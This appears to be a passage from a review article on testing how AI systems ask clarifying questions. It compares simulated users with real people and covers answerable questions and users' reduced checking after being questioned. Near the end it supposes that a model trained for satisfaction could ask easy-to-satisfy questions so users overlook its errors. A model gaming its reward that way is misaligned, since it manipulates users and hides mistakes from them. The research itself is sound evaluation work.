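A benchmark can still add a combined score such as regret, as long as it includes both clear and unclear requests and shows how the ranking changes with the penalty for asking a question.

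## Do scores from simulated users hold for real people?

Most tests of question asking use simulated users because recruiting people for every test is expensive. Results from tests with real people are also hard to repeat, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out. A simulated user can play the same customer for any number of AI systems.

Simulated users are usually better informed and more consistent than people. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user reveals a hidden detail whenever a question matches it, and otherwise gives a stock reply such as "I haven't decided yet". Its rules don't allow for users who misread a question, run out of patience or change their minds. "I haven't decided yet" also counts as a sign of a bad question, although a person who says it may be glad that somebody raised the point.

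Some benchmarks add such faults on purpose. Ta and colleagues, for example, simulate users who are vague or contradict themselves. But it's hard to know how often a simulated user should make mistakes, because studies of real people found different error rates. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people answered a system's questions about a product they were looking for. Between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the product's description, and some people gave up because they were tired or found the questions irrelevant. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), users answered correctly 95% of the time and were unsure 3.5% of the time, which leaves about 1.5% wrong. The best possible yes-or-no question has an expected information gain (EIG) of 0.89 bits if 1.5% of answers are wrong, but only 0.39 bits if 15% are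 wrong.

### Questions that users can answer

An AI system can ask for exactly the right fact and still not get it because the user doesn't know it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied which information helps coding agents and which questions users can answer. The study started with 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. GPT-5 rewrote the reports to leave out certain kinds of information. Without asking any questions, an agent solved 23.7% of 700 of the shortened reports, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

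The researchers used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information mattered. They trained a program to predict success from which kinds of information a report contained. They then averaged how much adding each kind to different combinations of the others changed the prediction.

| Kind of information | Example | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 34% |
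| Implementation details | Which function to change | 18% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the fault | 14% |
| Expected behavior | The correct output | 11% |
| External references | A linked manual page | 7% |

It makes sense that error information came first, since an error message often shows where the program failed, but the order is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information most often missing isn't the most useful. This claim is doubtful because their table and text disagree about whether reports most often lack error information or the expected behavior.

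They call a question answerable if the full report contains the requested information and the shortened one doesn't. They used GPT-5 to judge which questions met this definition. Answerable questions tended to have four traits.

| Trait | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asks for a precise fact | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
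| Keeps the request small | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Asks for something the user can do or observe | Run a test and share the output | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, with rewards for questions that were answerable, asked for useful information, and avoided repetition and stock phrasing. Without any questions, the coding agent succeeded on 22.4% of 250 tasks. It succeeded on 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three tasks, but CLARITI asked only 3.0 questions per task compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

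Without the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4%, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 Nano had the same 34% share and reached 29.6% success. The share of answerable questions is therefore a poor predictor of success by itself.

GPT-5 also played the user in these tests and answered from the full report, so "answerable" meant, rather artificially, that the report contained the answer. One question was whether some unwanted spaces in a PDF also appeared in the HTML version. It counted as unanswerable because the report didn't mention this, although the person who reported the fault could probably have checked. A real user might also not know something that the report contains. So CLARITI's reduction of two questions per task holds for a user who knows exactly what is in the report, and it could be larger or smaller with people.

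### The same tasks with people and with models

One way to test a simulated user is to check whether people mistake it for a real one. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They took the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, so they could not reliably tell the two apart. This doesn't show that an AI system would get the same scores with simulated users as with real people, because a simulated user can sound human and still be far more helpful than most people.

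In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, to the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users.

Simulated users often gave all their details at once. One might open with a full name, email address and order number, where a person would mention only a return and a first name. If the agent gets the order number without asking, the test doesn't show whether it would have asked. The simulated users also complained less when something went wrong. Making them more realistic is not simple. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

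The choice of simulated user also affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that simulated the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then gave people 18 of these tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had passed in all five. The average success rate was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with participants in the United States, but the differences at individual levels were larger. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated users never had, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded in 60% of runs. Part of these differences comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with no successes in five runs can only score the same or higher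 when it is tried again, even with the same simulated user.

The agent's success rate also differed by the user's dialect. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the rate with a single simulated user can't match both.

Those tasks were not designed to test an agent's questions. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) comes closer, because its models have to turn unclear requests into database queries and can ask the user for clarification. Human experts played the user for seven models on 100 tasks. The models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.61 with their success rates with an ordinary GPT-4o simulated user, and at 0.84 with those for a version that had to choose from a fixed set of functions when replying. With only seven models, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger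 evidence that the restricted version behaves better. Ordinary simulated users responded inappropriately to as many as 67.4% of the questions they should have declined, and the restricted version to as few as 2.7%.

Simulated users can also be too strict. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) uses a simulated user that refuses to answer irrelevant questions, though the researchers suspect that real users would be much more helpful. In one example, the user asks what the dog in *Midsomer Murders* is called but wants to know its breed. If the AI asked which series they meant, a real person might well reply, "Any of them, I just want the breed," and so supply the missing fact in answer to a bad question.

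Some tests have found little difference in scores between simulated users and real people. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) replaced one of several simulated colleagues with a person. The people asked more clarifying questions than the simulated colleagues did, but the agent's results were similar with both.

### What a comparison has to show

These studies gave people and simulated users matching tasks but not identical questions. An asker's second question depends on the first reply, so the conversations soon diverge. A more direct test would give both groups the same recorded questions and compare how often each knows the answer, misunderstands the question, adds something useful or refuses to continue.

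Researchers still need whole conversations to find out whether the scores hold for real people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same. A correlation isn't enough, because scores from a simulated user could correlate perfectly with scores from conversations with people while being 20 points too high for every model.

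The comparison also has to include several askers. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested three existing ways of checking simulated users. None of them detected a simulated user whose feedback favored one agent, although that bias changed the agents' scores and ranks.

Finally, participants should have their own goals. In the customer-service studies, participants followed written instructions, so they had little reason to change their minds about what they wanted.

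*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) shows why a correct ranking can still leave out something important. The researchers used simulated users to train Qwen3-8B to ask about details missing from the description of a photograph. When each model could ask one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details from patient simulated users, and the untrained model recovered 27.7%. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from asking.

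Seventy-six people then described photographs and answered the models' questions for as long as they liked, up to 15 per photograph. The models' ranking held with these real users. Over 456 rounds, the trained model's questions improved the match with the photograph's reference description about twice as much as the untrained model's did.

The number of questions people answered was harder to predict. The researchers had also built an impatient simulated user, whose limit on questions is drawn at random before the conversation starts. On average, it answers about two thirds of the questions allowed, regardless of their quality. People answered only 2.8 of the 15 possible questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, so their patience would depend partly on the questions. Training with the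 impatient simulated user brought no clear benefit.

It's unclear whether the trained model was less work for people. Its questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers, so a whole exchange averaged 267 words instead of 195. But the rounds were shorter, at 440 seconds instead of 534.

### Feeling understood and checking less

Being asked a question can also change how a person treats the answer that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people. Each used an assistant to work through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each response, and the other half got the response immediately.

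Every decision had three parts, each combining a stated requirement with an unstated preference. For the lock, the requirement might be installation within a week, and the preference might be whether to install it oneself. The two questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance, and these always fit the person's answers. But two of the three responses each person saw broke one stated requirement, for example by recommending a self-installed lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

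| Measure | Answered questions | No questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Time spent reviewing a response | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Accepted responses with an error unchanged | 52% | 39% |

People who answered questions were more willing than the other group to accept a response, whether it was right or wrong. Their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for correct responses than for faulty ones, about the same as the 22-point difference in the other group. The questions seem to have made people less demanding without affecting how well they told good responses from bad ones.

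People who answered questions caught fewer errors in the parts of the response that the questions had covered. When the error was in one of those parts, they accepted 60% of the responses and pointed out the error in 23% of cases. When it was in the remaining part, they accepted 43% and pointed out the error in 37%. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ reliably between the two main groups, so a questionnaire about trust would probably not have detected the effect.

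The experiment can't show whether the questions caused this. People who answered them also received a response that followed their preferences, while everyone else received one that followed preferences the researchers picked at random. A tailored response may look more trustworthy even without the questions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that both explanations fit their data. An experiment could test them separately by adding one group that answers questions but gets an untailored response, and another that gets a tailored response without answering any.

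Satisfaction is a risky measure of question quality. Both groups saw the same number of errors, yet the group that answered questions was more satisfied. Some of this extra satisfaction was deserved, because the responses suited that group better. Its members asked for changes based on their preferences in 11% of cases, compared with 19% in the other group. But a model trained to maximize satisfaction could learn to ask about preferences that are easy to satisfy, and users would then be less likely to notice its other mistakes.

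Most benchmarks with simulated users can't detect this problem because the scorer compares the final answer with the hidden intent, so nobody has to decide whether to check the answer. Using a model to rate satisfaction wouldn't help much either, since GPT-5.1 rated interactions with the agent more favorably than people did in the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues. A study with people can measure the effect by planting errors, as Zheng and colleagues did, and reporting separately how often users accept correct and faulty responses.
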